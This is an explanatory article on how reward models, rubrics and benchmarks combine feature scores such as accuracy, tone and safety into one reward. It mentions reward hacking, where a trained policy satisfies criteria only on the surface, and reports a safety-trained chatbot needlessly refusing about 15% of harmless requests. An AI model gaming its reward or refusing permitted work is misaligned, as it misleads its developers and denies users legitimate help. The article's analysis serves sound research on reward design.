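# Combining Feature Scores into an Overall Judgement in Reward Models and Rubrics

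## What does it mean to score a response feature by feature?

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often judge a reply by grading several features separately, such as its accuracy, tone and safety, and then combining the grades into one overall score. They can use that score to rank models against each other or to train a new one. The formula or procedure that combines the grades is called an *aggregation rule*. Two aggregation rules can put the same pair of replies in opposite orders even when the grades are the same.

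The text a user sends is the *prompt*, and the text the model returns is the *response*. The model gives every possible response some probability, so a developer who sends the same prompt sixteen times will usually get sixteen different texts. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* defines the *policy*, the model being trained, as a probability distribution over responses. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program makes repeated attempts, receives a number called a *reward* for each one, and becomes more likely to repeat those with higher rewards.

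For a sum or a piece of code, a short program can check the answer and assign the reward. No such program exists for a letter of condolence or a question about medicines, so developers use a judge or a reward model instead. A *judge* is a person or a language model that scores a response against stated standards. A *reward model* is a model trained, usually on people's preferences, to give any response a numerical score.

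### From preferences to rewards

Reward models learn from comparisons. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. To turn the picks into scores, developers use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of someone preferring response $i$ to response $j$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

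$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A lead of one point raises a response's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. During training, the reward model scores both responses and is adjusted to reduce the loss, $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$. The loss is large when the rejected response has the higher score, so each training step pushes the two scores towards the annotator's ranking.

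Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the preference probabilities, so a reward of 3.2 is meaningful only in comparison with another response's reward. The data also records which response the annotator preferred but not why, so it doesn't show whether she chose a response for its accuracy despite its tone.

Once there is a source of rewards, the policy can learn from them. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares a policy's responses with one another. Developers sample a group of $G$ responses to one prompt, obtain a reward for each, and compute each response's *advantage*:

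$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A response that earned more than the group's average reward has a positive advantage, and the training step makes it more probable, while a response below the average becomes less probable. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used groups of sixteen. The absolute level of the rewards doesn't affect the advantages here either, since they stay the same if all sixteen rewards are doubled or increased by a constant.

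GRPO can train on rewards from any source. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) objects to using it with preference labels as if they marked right answers. A preference label only records that one response beat another, and this use ignores the probabilistic structure that the Bradley-Terry formula supplies.

### Rubrics, criteria and weights

To know what to look for, a judge usually uses a *rubric*, a tool that came into the field from educational testing. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define it as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing what a model writes. They say the criteria should be in plain language, have explicit relations to one another, divide into mutually independent units, and be checkable in a way that someone else could repeat. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026),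 a survey of rubric-based reward models that has not been peer reviewed, reports that criteria are rarely fully independent in practice, but that many methods assume they are.

A rubric for a prompt $x$ is a list of pairs $(c_k, w_k)$, where $c_k$ is a *criterion* and $w_k$ is its *weight*, a number meant to express how much the criterion counts. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) gives "The answer cites the correct theorem" as an example of a criterion, which a judge can answer with a yes or a no. A criterion is narrower than a feature. For example, accuracy is a feature, and citing the correct theorem is one of many criteria that bear on it.

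Lambert reprints a rubric for grading responses to a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. Five of its ten criteria are tagged "Hard Rule", including that the response lists exactly five artifacts and that each comes from a different culture and period. The other five are tagged "Principle" and cover things like clear organisation and engaging language. Oddly, one of the hard rules is that the response conveys a sense of intrigue and mystery, which is highly subjective. These tags act as coarse weights. Other rubrics use numerical weights, and *Autorubric* (2026), an open-source framework for rubric grading, also allows negative ones, which subtract points when a response has a specified fault.

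### Why take quality apart, and why put it back together

A single grade gives a developer little to act on. If a response gets 6 out of 10, the developer cannot tell whether it lost points for a factual error or a curt manner, whereas separate grades show the reason. Rubrics can also be used on tasks that answer checkers cannot grade. Lambert dates their rise in training to late 2024 and 2025, when developers were trying to extend reinforcement learning beyond checkable problems and wanted nearly checkable criteria for everything else.

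Gunjal and colleagues tested whether this works in medicine. They trained models on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of clinical conversations with rubrics by physicians, and tested them on 1,000 others. When the judge gave each training response a mark from 1 to 10, the trained model scored 23.9%. When the judge also saw a reference answer, the model scored 31.7%. Rubrics that a language model wrote without a reference answer led to 32.0%, rubrics that it wrote with one led to 35.9%, and the physicians' rubrics led to 34.8%. Compared with the 1-to-10 mark alone, using either a rubric or a reference answer raised the score by about eight points, and using a rubric written with a reference answer raised it by twelve.

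Two things weaken this as evidence for scoring features separately. First, the test was itself a rubric, which may favour models trained on rubrics, although in a parallel experiment on science questions the researchers also saw relative gains of up to 7% on a multiple-choice test. Second, the judge in the rubric runs read all the criteria and gave one mark, which is *implicit aggregation*. Under *explicit aggregation*, the judge would have scored each criterion separately, and a fixed formula would have combined the scores. The experiment therefore supports giving a judge criteria more directly than it supports splitting the judgement up. Splitting can even make judgements worse. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhang in which judges gave better verdicts on tasks that demand completeness when they used a detailed rubric to reach one overall verdict than when they checked items one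 at a time. Item-by-item checking made it harder to notice what the response had left out.

However fine the grades, the feature scores have to be combined. Suppose one response is more accurate and another has better tone. Neither is better overall, and they cannbe ranked, until somebody decides how much accuracy is worth relative to tone. This decision is unnecessary when one response is at least as good on every feature and better on some, but many pairs are not like that. Training with GRPO also requires a single score, because each $r_i$ in the formula is one number rather than a list.

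People use the overall score either to measure a model or to train it. In measurement, the model stays fixed, and its score goes into a comparison table or informs a decision about release. HealthBench serves this purpose, with 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. In training, the score is the reward, and the model changes to increase it. A badly chosen weight does limited harm in measurement, because it misstates the model's quality without changing the model. In training, it pushes the model towards whatever the score overvalues, including responses that satisfy the criteria only on the surface, a failure that developers call *reward hacking*.

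A benchmark averages scores over thousands of prompts, so the level of each score also affects the result, whereas GRPO uses only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt.

### One question, two verdicts

Suppose a man who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen as well. Response A is accurate but rather cold. Response B is warm and reassuring but gets some facts wrong. A judge scores each feature from 0 to 1, and a weighted sum combines the scores. The numbers in this example are made up.

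| | Accuracy | Tone | Safety | Overall, weights 0.5 / 0.2 / 0.3 | Overall, weights 0.3 / 0.4 / 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Response B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.79 |

With the first weights, A's score is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.77$, and A wins by 0.08. With the second weights, B wins by 0.12, even though the feature scores are the same.

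Both responses have the same safety score, so safety doesn't affect which one wins. A leads by 0.4 on accuracy and B leads by 0.6 on tone, so A wins whenever accuracy weighs more than 1.5 times as much as tone. That ratio is 2.5 in the first set of weights and 0.75 in the second. With weights of 0.42 on accuracy and 0.28 on tone, both responses score exactly 0.73.

Suppose A and B form a GRPO group of two. Their average reward is 0.73 under either set of weights. Under the first set, A's advantage is +1 and B's is −1 (dividing by the standard deviation of the two rewards), and under the second set the signs swap. The weights therefore determine whether the policy learns to write more like A or more like B, and in a group this small the size of the margin between the two rewards makes no difference. In larger groups the margins have some effect, but the weights still help determine which responses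 score above the average.

Besides the weights, that table reflects a choice to add the scores. A weighted sum gives B full credit for its tone, however inaccurate the response is. The man with the tablets might reasonably think that a reassuring manner is worth little when the facts are wrong, or even that it makes matters worse. No set of fixed weights can express that, because the problem comes from adding the scores, which is legitimate only under certain conditions.

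### Three meanings of "interaction"

Saying that accuracy and tone *interact* in this example can mean three things. The first is dependence in value, where how much one feature is worth depends on the level of another. For example, warmth improves a correct answer but makes a wrong one more misleading. The second is the *halo effect*, where a judge's score for one feature shifts because of another feature or the general impression, as when B's warmth raises its accuracy mark from 0.5 to 0.6. The third is correlation, where two features tend to occur together across many responses, as they would if the more accurate responses were also the more polite ones.

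The word "interaction" best suits dependence in value, since the other two already have their own names. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* describes such dependence, noting that one dimension's contribution to the reward can depend on the values of the others. Safety is the typical case, because a failure there may cancel everything else. The halo effect has a longer history in this setting. According to the same survey, educators adopted separate scoring largely to make examiners rely less on overall impressions.

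The three are easy to confuse in data. If a judge's scores for accuracy and tone are correlated across a thousand responses, the judge may be letting one score influence the other, or the more accurate responses may really have better tone. Under either explanation, it is still an open question whether a kind tone makes a wrong answer any better.

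## How do trained reward models combine feature scores?

A reward model can learn from data both the score of each feature and the rule that combines the scores. In the simplest designs, the model learns only the scores, and developers choose the weights. Other designs fit the weights to data, let them change with the prompt, or replace the weighted sum with a different rule. Researchers published most of these designs in 2023 and 2024. Newer models have since surpassed their benchmark results, but the formulas still show what each kind of rule can express.

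Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response and $r_i(x,y)$ for the score of feature $i$. A weighted sum is then

$$R(x,y)=\sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y)$$

### Fixed weights over predicted attributes

NVIDIA built a series of datasets for training reward models on separate attributes. For *HelpSteer* (2023), annotators rated responses on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A high score for complexity or verbosity doesn't necessarily mean a response is good, and a developer may well want to give verbosity a negative weight.

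Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, collected 21,362 more rated responses and trained reward models on them. They added a linear layer to a language model to turn its internal representation of a finished response into five numbers, one for each attribute. Training reduces the squared difference between these numbers and the annotators' ratings, and a weighted sum of the five can then serve as the overall score. They argue that verbosity should be predicted separately because longer responses tend to be more helpful, so a model trained only on which response was preferred may learn to reward length itself.

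Their largest model scored 92.0% on RewardBench, the best result on the public leaderboard in June 2024. RewardBench contains 2,985 pairs of responses, and the reward model should give the better response in each pair the higher score.

The separate attributes may not have contributed much to the ranking. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained one model on all five attributes and another on helpfulness alone, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter model. The first scored 92.4% and the second 93.0%. The difference is small, but there is no sign that the other four attributes improved the ranking. Correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94 in the HelpSteer2 ratings, so a separate score for correctness adds little information. The HelpSteer guidelines also define helpfulness as how useful the *overall* response is. Annotators therefore already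 weigh accuracy against wordiness when they rate it, and the developers don't have to choose any weights.

### Fitting the weights to a ranking

Developers who know how they want responses ranked can work backwards to the weights. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, did this at OpenAI for requests that a chatbot should refuse, and for harmless requests that merely look dangerous. They broke the desired behaviour into yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response contains judgmental language". A grader model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true, and a weighted sum of these probabilities corrects the score of an ordinary reward model that had learned only about helpfulness:

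$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y)=R_{\text{rm}}(x,y)+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

To find the weights, the researchers generated four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that deserves a refusal, these might be one perfect refusal, two refusals with faults such as a judgmental tone, and one response with the forbidden content. The written policy fixes their order. For every pair in which $a$ ranks above $b$, the fitting procedure then reduces the *hinge loss*:

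$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1+R_{\text{tot}}(x,b)-R_{\text{tot}}(x,a)\bigr)$$

The loss is zero when the better response scores at least one point higher, and otherwise it grows with the shortfall. Because $R_{\text{rm}}$ is part of the total, the weights depend on that reward model's mistakes, and another model would need a new fit. Each type of response has only about twenty weights, fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate.

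Some of the inputs to this sum are themselves products. Mu and colleagues grouped the statements into classes such as "ideal", "less good" and "unacceptable", and computed the probability of each class by multiplying the probabilities of the statements that define it. In a simplified version, an ideal refusal is one that refuses and isn't judgmental, so its probability before normalisation is $p(\text{refuses})\times(1-p(\text{judgmental}))$. If a rewrite lowers the probability of judgmental language from 0.9 to 0.1, the product rises by 0.72 when the probability of refusal is 0.9, but by only 0.08 when it is 0.1. The value of avoiding judgmental language therefore depends on whether the response refuses, even though the last step is a plain sum, but someone has to know about this dependence in advance and write it into a class.

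Human evaluators compared the chatbot trained on this reward with two others, one trained on helpfulness data alone and one that also had human safety ratings:

| Training data or reward | Free of unsafe content | No needless refusal | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

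F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it drops sharply when either is low. The chatbot trained with human ratings was the safest of the three, but it lost on F1 because it refused about 15% of the harmless requests. A developer who cared much more about unsafe content than about needless refusals could reasonably rank the three differently. The experiment changed both the source of the safety data and the reward formula, so it doesn't show how much the fitted weights contributed.

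### ArmoRM and weights that depend on the prompt

Fixed weights give safety the same importance whether a question is about explosives or algebra. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) argued in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* that safety should count heavily for the first and hardly at all for the second. Their reward model, ArmoRM, works in four steps.

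1. **Scoring the attributes.** The researchers started with an eight-billion-parameter reward model that had already learned from preferences, and froze it. On top they trained a linear layer to predict 19 ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, from eight datasets.
2. **Removing length.** Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity. The weights in the next step can't be negative, so no choice of weights would have cancelled this. The researchers therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others, $r_i' = r_i-\lambda_i r_{\text{verbose}}$, and chose each $\lambda_i$ so that $r_i'$ had zero correlation with verbosity across a reference dataset.
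3. **Setting the weights.** A small neural network, the *gating network*, reads the frozen model's representation of the prompt and returns 19 weights $g_i(x)$. A function called softmax makes them positive and makes them add up to 1. The overall score is $R(x,y)=\sum_i g_i(x)\,r_i'(x,y)$.
4. **Training the gate.** With everything else frozen, the researchers trained the gating network on ten preference datasets with the Bradley-Terry loss. It learns whichever weights best reproduce the annotators' choices.

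Putting the second step into the third gives

$$R(x,y)=\sum_i g_i(x)\,r_i(x,y)-\Bigl(\sum_i g_i(x)\lambda_i\Bigr)r_{\text{verbose}}(x,y)$$

so ArmoRM has a penalty on length whose size varies with the prompt. The correction removes the correlation only on average over the reference data. A long response to a prompt that needs one still pays the penalty.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on a version of RewardBench that includes some older test sets. The Bradley-Terry model that supplied its frozen base, which is the same size, scored 83.6, and a HelpSteer2 model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. Most of the gain over the Bradley-Terry model came from difficult chat comparisons (65.1 to 76.8) and reasoning (86.4 to 97.3), while the score for easy chat fell slightly. ArmoRM also differs from the Bradley-Terry model in its rating data and length correction, so its gate may not account for all of the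 5.4-point gain.

The gate sets the weights from the prompt alone, without using the response. Suppose it returns weights of 0.5 for accuracy, 0.2 for tone and 0.3 for safety when the man asks about ibuprofen. Raising a response's tone score from 0.4 to 1.0 then adds $0.2\times0.6=0.12$ to its overall score, whether its accuracy score is 0.9 or 0.1. ArmoRM can give tone less weight on medical questions, but it can't reduce that weight because a particular response is wrong.

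Within any single comparison, ArmoRM is a fixed weighted sum, even with its gate. Bradley-Terry training and GRPO both compare responses to the same prompt, and the gate gives all of those responses the same weights.

A feature score can depend on other qualities of the response, because the layer that predicts each attribute takes the whole response as input. For example, the predicted helpfulness score can already be low for a kind but wrong answer, provided that annotators rated such answers low. However, the developer can't inspect or adjust this dependence, because it is part of the helpfulness score itself.

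### Combining the scores non-linearly

A neural network that sees information about all the features of a response can learn dependences between them. DMoERM, which Quan (2024), in *DMoERM*, built for mostly Chinese conversations, contains such a network. A router first assigns the prompt to one of five kinds of task. Each task has its own set of expert models, each trained to judge one capability. Roleplay, for instance, has six, including empathy and conversational sense. A small two-layer network then produces the reward:

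$$r=\sigma\bigl(W_1\,\text{PReLU}(W_0 z+B_0)+B_1\bigr)$$

Here $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and PReLU is a function whose slope changes at zero. That change in slope keeps the network from reducing to another weighted sum, so the effect of one input can depend on the others.

The input $z$ consists of the experts' internal representations joined together, not their feature scores. Quan removed the part of each expert that produces a score, reasoning that the internal representations might hold correlations between capabilities that the final scores lose. This gives the network more information, but nobody can tell how much empathy counted towards a reward, because the network receives no empathy score.

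On roleplay, a single model trained on overall preferences agreed with human rankings on 56% of the test pairs. The individual experts reached 80% to 86% on their own capabilities, and the combined model reached 68% on overall preferences. Across the tasks, DMoERM beat the alternatives, which included taking the mean or the minimum over several reward models, by six to eight percentage points. But training the combining network also used 40% of the preference data that the first stage had not used, so the rise from 56% to 68% doesn't isolate the benefit of non-linearity.

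Quan also ran a small study in which human annotators compared 200 pairs of responses. Those who first judged five separate capabilities agreed with one another on the overall winner more often than those who picked a winner straight away.

A different non-linear rule needs no extra network. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, started from a definition of success: a response should be good on every feature at once. They call a response good on feature $i$ if people would prefer it, on that feature, to some reference response. According to the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this is $\sigma(r_i-r_i^{\text{ref}})$. If the judgements on different features are independent, the probability that the response is good on all of them is the product of the separate probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a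 sum:

$$u(x,y)=\sum_i \log\sigma\bigl(r_i(x,y)-r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\bigr)$$

Suppose one response scores 3 on helpfulness and −3 on harmlessness, relative to the references, and another scores 0 on both. Both responses have raw scores that add up to 0. After the transformation, the first gets $-0.05-3.05=-3.10$ and the second gets $-0.69-0.69=-1.39$, so the balanced response scores higher. The first has about a 4.5% chance of being good on both features, and the second has a 25% chance.

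The log-sigmoid function is steep below the reference and almost flat above it. Raising a score from −3 to −2 adds 0.92, while raising one from 3 to 4 adds 0.03. No term can exceed zero, so a response with average tone gains at most 0.69 from becoming warmer. This limits how much tone can compensate for a factual error.

The log-sigmoid sum still scores each feature in a separate term, so raising tone from −3 to −2 adds 0.92 whether or not the response is accurate. The independence assumption allows this separation. The paper says that without the assumption the problem has no general solution, because separate reward models measure how good a response is on each feature but not how the features interact. The sum limits compensation between features, but because its terms are separate, it can't represent warmth making a wrong answer worse.

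The reference score matters as much as the log-sigmoid curve. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so without a reference the curve bends at an arbitrary point. In a test on helpfulness alone, the log-sigmoid without a reference did worse than the raw reward, and subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference. The choice of reference also sets the balance between features, in place of weights. Lowering the reference for helpfulness puts more responses on the flat part of the curve, so further training concentrates on harmlessness.

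For their main test, the researchers compared the log-sigmoid sum with a weighted sum of the raw rewards, trying helpfulness weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and keeping the best. They used each rule both to train a policy and to pick the best of up to 191 responses from an unchanged policy. The log-sigmoid sum more often produced responses that beat the original policy's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The weighted sum tended to produce responses that were strong on one and weak on the other.

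Picking from an unchanged policy is the cleaner comparison because only the combining rule differs between the two runs. However, the measure of success favours the log-sigmoid sum, because a response counted as a win only if it was above the median on both features, which is close to what that rule maximises. Someone willing to trade a little harmlessness for a lot of helpfulness would have scored the two rules differently.

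### Keeping one feature out of the sum

A developer may not want gains in other qualities to make up for a lack of safety. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, removed safety from the reward and made it a constraint. They asked annotators to compare responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained a reward model $R$ for helpfulness and a *cost model* $C$ for harm. The cost model also learned from labels that marked each response as safe or unsafe. These labels set zero cost as the border between safe and unsafe responses, which gives a limit on the cost a clear meaning.

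The researchers first wrote down the condition that every response should have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for all possible responses, so they settled for a limit $\tau$ on the average cost:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]\le \tau$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters. To solve the problem, they used a *Lagrange multiplier*, a number $\lambda\ge0$ that sets the price of harm. At each step, the policy learns to increase $R-\lambda C$, and then the algorithm updates $\lambda$. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which carries the method over to multimodal models, gives the update as

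$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

where $J_C$ is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit and $\alpha$ sets the speed. While the policy is too harmful, $J_C$ is positive and the price of harm rises. Once the policy is safe enough, the price falls and helpfulness counts for more.

So at any given moment, Safe RLHF still trains on a weighted sum. The developers choose a limit, and the algorithm searches for the weight that meets it. The limit applies to the average cost, so although helpfulness can't make up for exceeding it, harmless responses can offset a harmful one. With $\tau=0$, for example, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +5 average −0.4, which meets the limit.

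Dai and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model in three rounds of Safe RLHF, and the share of harmful responses fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Much of that drop may come from the new prompts and annotations in each round. Their comparison with fixed weights is better evidence about the combining rule. They trained policies on $R-\nu C$ with seven values of $\nu$ from 0.01 to 100. The very low and very high values improved one feature at the other's expense. The middle values, 1 and 2, did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF. They tried no values between 2 and 5, so a finer search might have found a fixed weight that did as well, but it would have required training a policy for every candidate.

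In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used the same mathematics to address a different problem. A reward model only approximates human judgement, and beyond a certain score, which they call the *proxy point*, further increases make the responses worse. In a weighted sum, each component has its own proxy point, so there is no single moment at which to stop training.

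Their experiments used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking or informing. The researchers used an average of other automatic measures of text quality in place of human ratings. When they trained on either reward alone, quality rose and then fell. They then fitted a surface to quality as a function of both scores, and its peak was not at the pair of scores where quality had peaked in the separate runs. The best target for one score therefore depends on the other, so developers who tune each reward model separately will set the wrong targets.

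The remedy is to give each reward a target $\theta_i$ at its proxy point:

$$\max_\pi\min_{\mu\ge0}\; v_0+\sum_i\mu_i\,(v_i-\theta_i)$$

Here $v_i$ is the policy's average reward on component $i$, and in the versions the researchers favoured, $v_0$ measures how close the policy $\pi$ stays to the original model. Each multiplier $\mu_i$ acts as a weight that grows while its reward is below target and shrinks once the reward is above it. A reward that has passed its target can still rise as training improves the others, so one variant requires each reward to equal its target and pushes it back down when it overshoots. The researchers report better evaluation scores with constraints than without. But they had to consult the true measure of quality repeatedly to find the targets, which would be expensive with human raters.

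Later papers have continued to use the constrained design. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method of Moskovitz and colleagues to a single learned reward model. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) restates Dai and colleagues' problem and enforces the constraint with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model writes its response.

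The same paper describes two successors that replace the limit on average cost. HC-RLHF (2025) requires a safety guarantee that holds with high statistical confidence, and RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs.

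## How do rubrics turn criterion verdicts into one score?

People who score with rubrics usually write the combining rule down instead of fitting it to preferences. A judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and a short program adds up the weights of the criteria that it meets. Because one prompt may have seven criteria and another twenty, the program then divides by the most that a response could have earned:

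$$S(x,y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,m_k(x,y)}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

Here $m_k$ is 1 if response $y$ meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. Faults have negative weights, but only the positive weights go into the denominator, so a response with every merit and no faults scores 1.

### Penalties and the denominator

Take the man who asks about ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets again, this time with an invented rubric of five criteria.

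| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | +8 | yes |
| Advises him to ask a pharmacist or doctor first | +6 | no |
| Suggests paracetamol as an alternative | +4 | yes |
| Uses plain, friendly language | +2 | yes |
| Tells him to stop his blood pressure tablets for now | −10 | yes |

The response earns $8+4+2-10=4$ out of a possible 20, so it scores 0.2. Without the bad advice it would have scored 0.7.

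If the developer had divided by the sum of all five weights, which is 10, the same response would score 0.4 and a perfect one would score 2. A rubric whose penalties outweigh its credits would have a negative denominator, so the worst responses would get the highest scores.

Another option is to reword the fault as a merit ("does not tell him to stop his tablets") with a weight of +10. The denominator becomes 30, and the response scores $14/30=0.47$. An empty response now scores 0.33, because it gives no bad advice, whereas under the first rule it scores 0. If $P$ is the total of the original positive weights and $N$ is the total size of the penalties, the new score is

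$$S'=\frac{P\,S+N}{P+N}$$

$P$ and $N$ are constant for any one prompt, so the two rules rank its responses identically and GRPO computes the same advantages from either. The rules differ on a benchmark, where rubrics with many reworded faults give every response a higher floor.

The signed score can also fall below zero. A response that gives the bad advice and whose only merit is friendly language scores −0.4. Developers who need a number between 0 and 1 can *clip* the score, replacing anything negative with 0. In training, clipping removes the difference between that response and one that gives the bad advice and has no merits (−0.5), because both then score 0. On a benchmark, the average can depend on whether developers clip before or after averaging. Scores of −0.4 and 0.8 on two questions average 0.2, but they average 0.4 if each score is clipped first.

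The formula also works when the judge gives marks instead of a yes or no. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) gives an example in which one positive criterion has a weight of 10 and a mark of 4, and another has a weight of 5 and a mark of 2. Together they add 50 to the numerator, and a fault with a weight of −10 and a mark of 3 subtracts 30. The denominator again counts full marks on the positive criteria only.

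Many developers weight all criteria equally. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) objects that this treats every verdict as equally reliable, although a judge can check a length limit almost without error and has much more trouble with tone. Experts can set the weights instead, which *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) calls costly and hard to scale. The paper also describes two automatic methods. MAPLE has several language models compare the criteria in pairs and fits a Bradley-Terry model to the results. RRD gives less weight to criteria whose verdicts are correlated, so that a response doesn't earn the same credit twice, but it ignores how important each criterion is.

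### From one response to a benchmark score

HealthBench, which 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop (*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, 2025), uses the signed version of the formula. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), the judge considers one criterion at a time, the program adds the signed weights of the met criteria and divides by the sum of all positive weights, and the benchmark score is the average over questions.

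Each question therefore counts equally, however long its rubric. A 10-point criterion makes up half of the available credit when the positive weights add up to 20, and a tenth when they add up to 100. Physicians' weights express importance within a single conversation, so a 10 in one rubric needn't indicate the same importance as a 10 in another.

An average can also hide rare, serious failures. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that models' scores on HealthBench fell by a third when measured by worst-case performance. A weighted average can also hide a serious failure within a single conversation. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for health chatbots, averages six marks from 1 to 5. With equal weights, five 5s and one 1 average 4.33. The benchmark's documentation warns that the average is not a safety gate.

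Some benchmarks turn the sum into a pass or a fail. In *AsymmetryZero* (2026), a panel of judges decides each criterion by strict majority vote, and the task passes if the weighted sum reaches a threshold $\tau$. This makes some criteria compulsory even if they aren't labelled that way. For example, if the weights are positive and add up to 1 and the threshold is 0.8, a response that fails any criterion with a weight above 0.2 can't pass. A response can fail several smaller criteria and still pass if their weights total no more than 0.2.

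### Passing scores up a tree

Long rubrics are easier to write as a tree. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can reproduce machine learning research from scratch, using one such rubric for each of 20 papers. The top of each tree is the whole task, the branches below it are the paper's main contributions, and the leaves are requirements small enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total, and each rubric took weeks to write with one of the paper's original authors.

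The judge passes or fails each leaf. The score of every node above the leaves is the weighted average of the scores directly below it, and the score at the top is the *Replication Score*. Some leaves are for matching the paper's results and others are for writing the right code or running it, so a submission can earn partial credit for an experiment that never produced the right result.

In this scheme, a weight is relative to the other nodes under the same parent. To find how much a leaf $\ell$ counts towards the total, one multiplies its share at each level on the way up:

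$$\text{share}(\ell)=\prod_{n\,\in\,\text{path}(\ell)}\frac{w_n}{\sum_{s\,\in\,\text{siblings}(n)}w_s}$$

where the siblings include $n$ itself. Grouping criteria thus changes their influence even if nobody touches the weights. Suppose a rubric has four criteria for accuracy and one for tone, all with a weight of 1. In a flat list, each is worth 20%. If the author puts the accuracy criteria on one branch and tone on another, with equal weights for the branches, tone is worth 50% and each accuracy criterion 12.5%.

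| | Accuracy criteria met | Tone criterion met | Flat list | Two branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response C | 3 of 4 | no | 0.60 | 0.375 |
| Response D | 1 of 4 | yes | 0.40 | 0.625 |

Weighting the branches 4 to 1 restores the flat shares. In a flat list, though, a feature gains influence whenever somebody splits one of its criteria in two, so the feature with the most criteria tends to dominate. A tree prevents this, but it can give far too much influence to a branch with a single minor criterion.

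The same thing happens one level higher in PaperBench. Its rubrics range from 94 to 2,551 nodes, but the overall score is a simple average over papers, so a typical leaf in the smallest rubric affects that score much more than a typical leaf in the largest.

### Letting the judge do the combining

All of these are forms of explicit aggregation. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., ICLR 2026) compares explicit with implicit aggregation. Its explicit rule is the normalised sum, with criteria that describe faults reworded to describe merits. In the implicit version, the judge sees each criterion labelled by importance and gives one overall mark from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescale to between 0 and 1.

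Besides the HealthBench experiment on who should write the rubrics, they ran a larger one with about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. Language models wrote a rubric for each prompt, with about 7.5 criteria on average. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the judge was GPT-4o-mini. For the explicit runs, the researchers set the weights by hand: 1.0 for "essential" criteria, 0.7 for "important", 0.3 for "optional" and 0.9 for "pitfall". They compared both methods with three others:

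- a mark from 1 to 10 with no rubric
- a mark from 1 to 10 with a reference answer to compare against
- the explicit rule with the same four generic criteria for every prompt, equally weighted

Gunjal and colleagues tested the medical models on HealthBench and the science models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Implicit aggregation did best overall. They say fixed weights offer more control but are "brittle" and hard to tune. The generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

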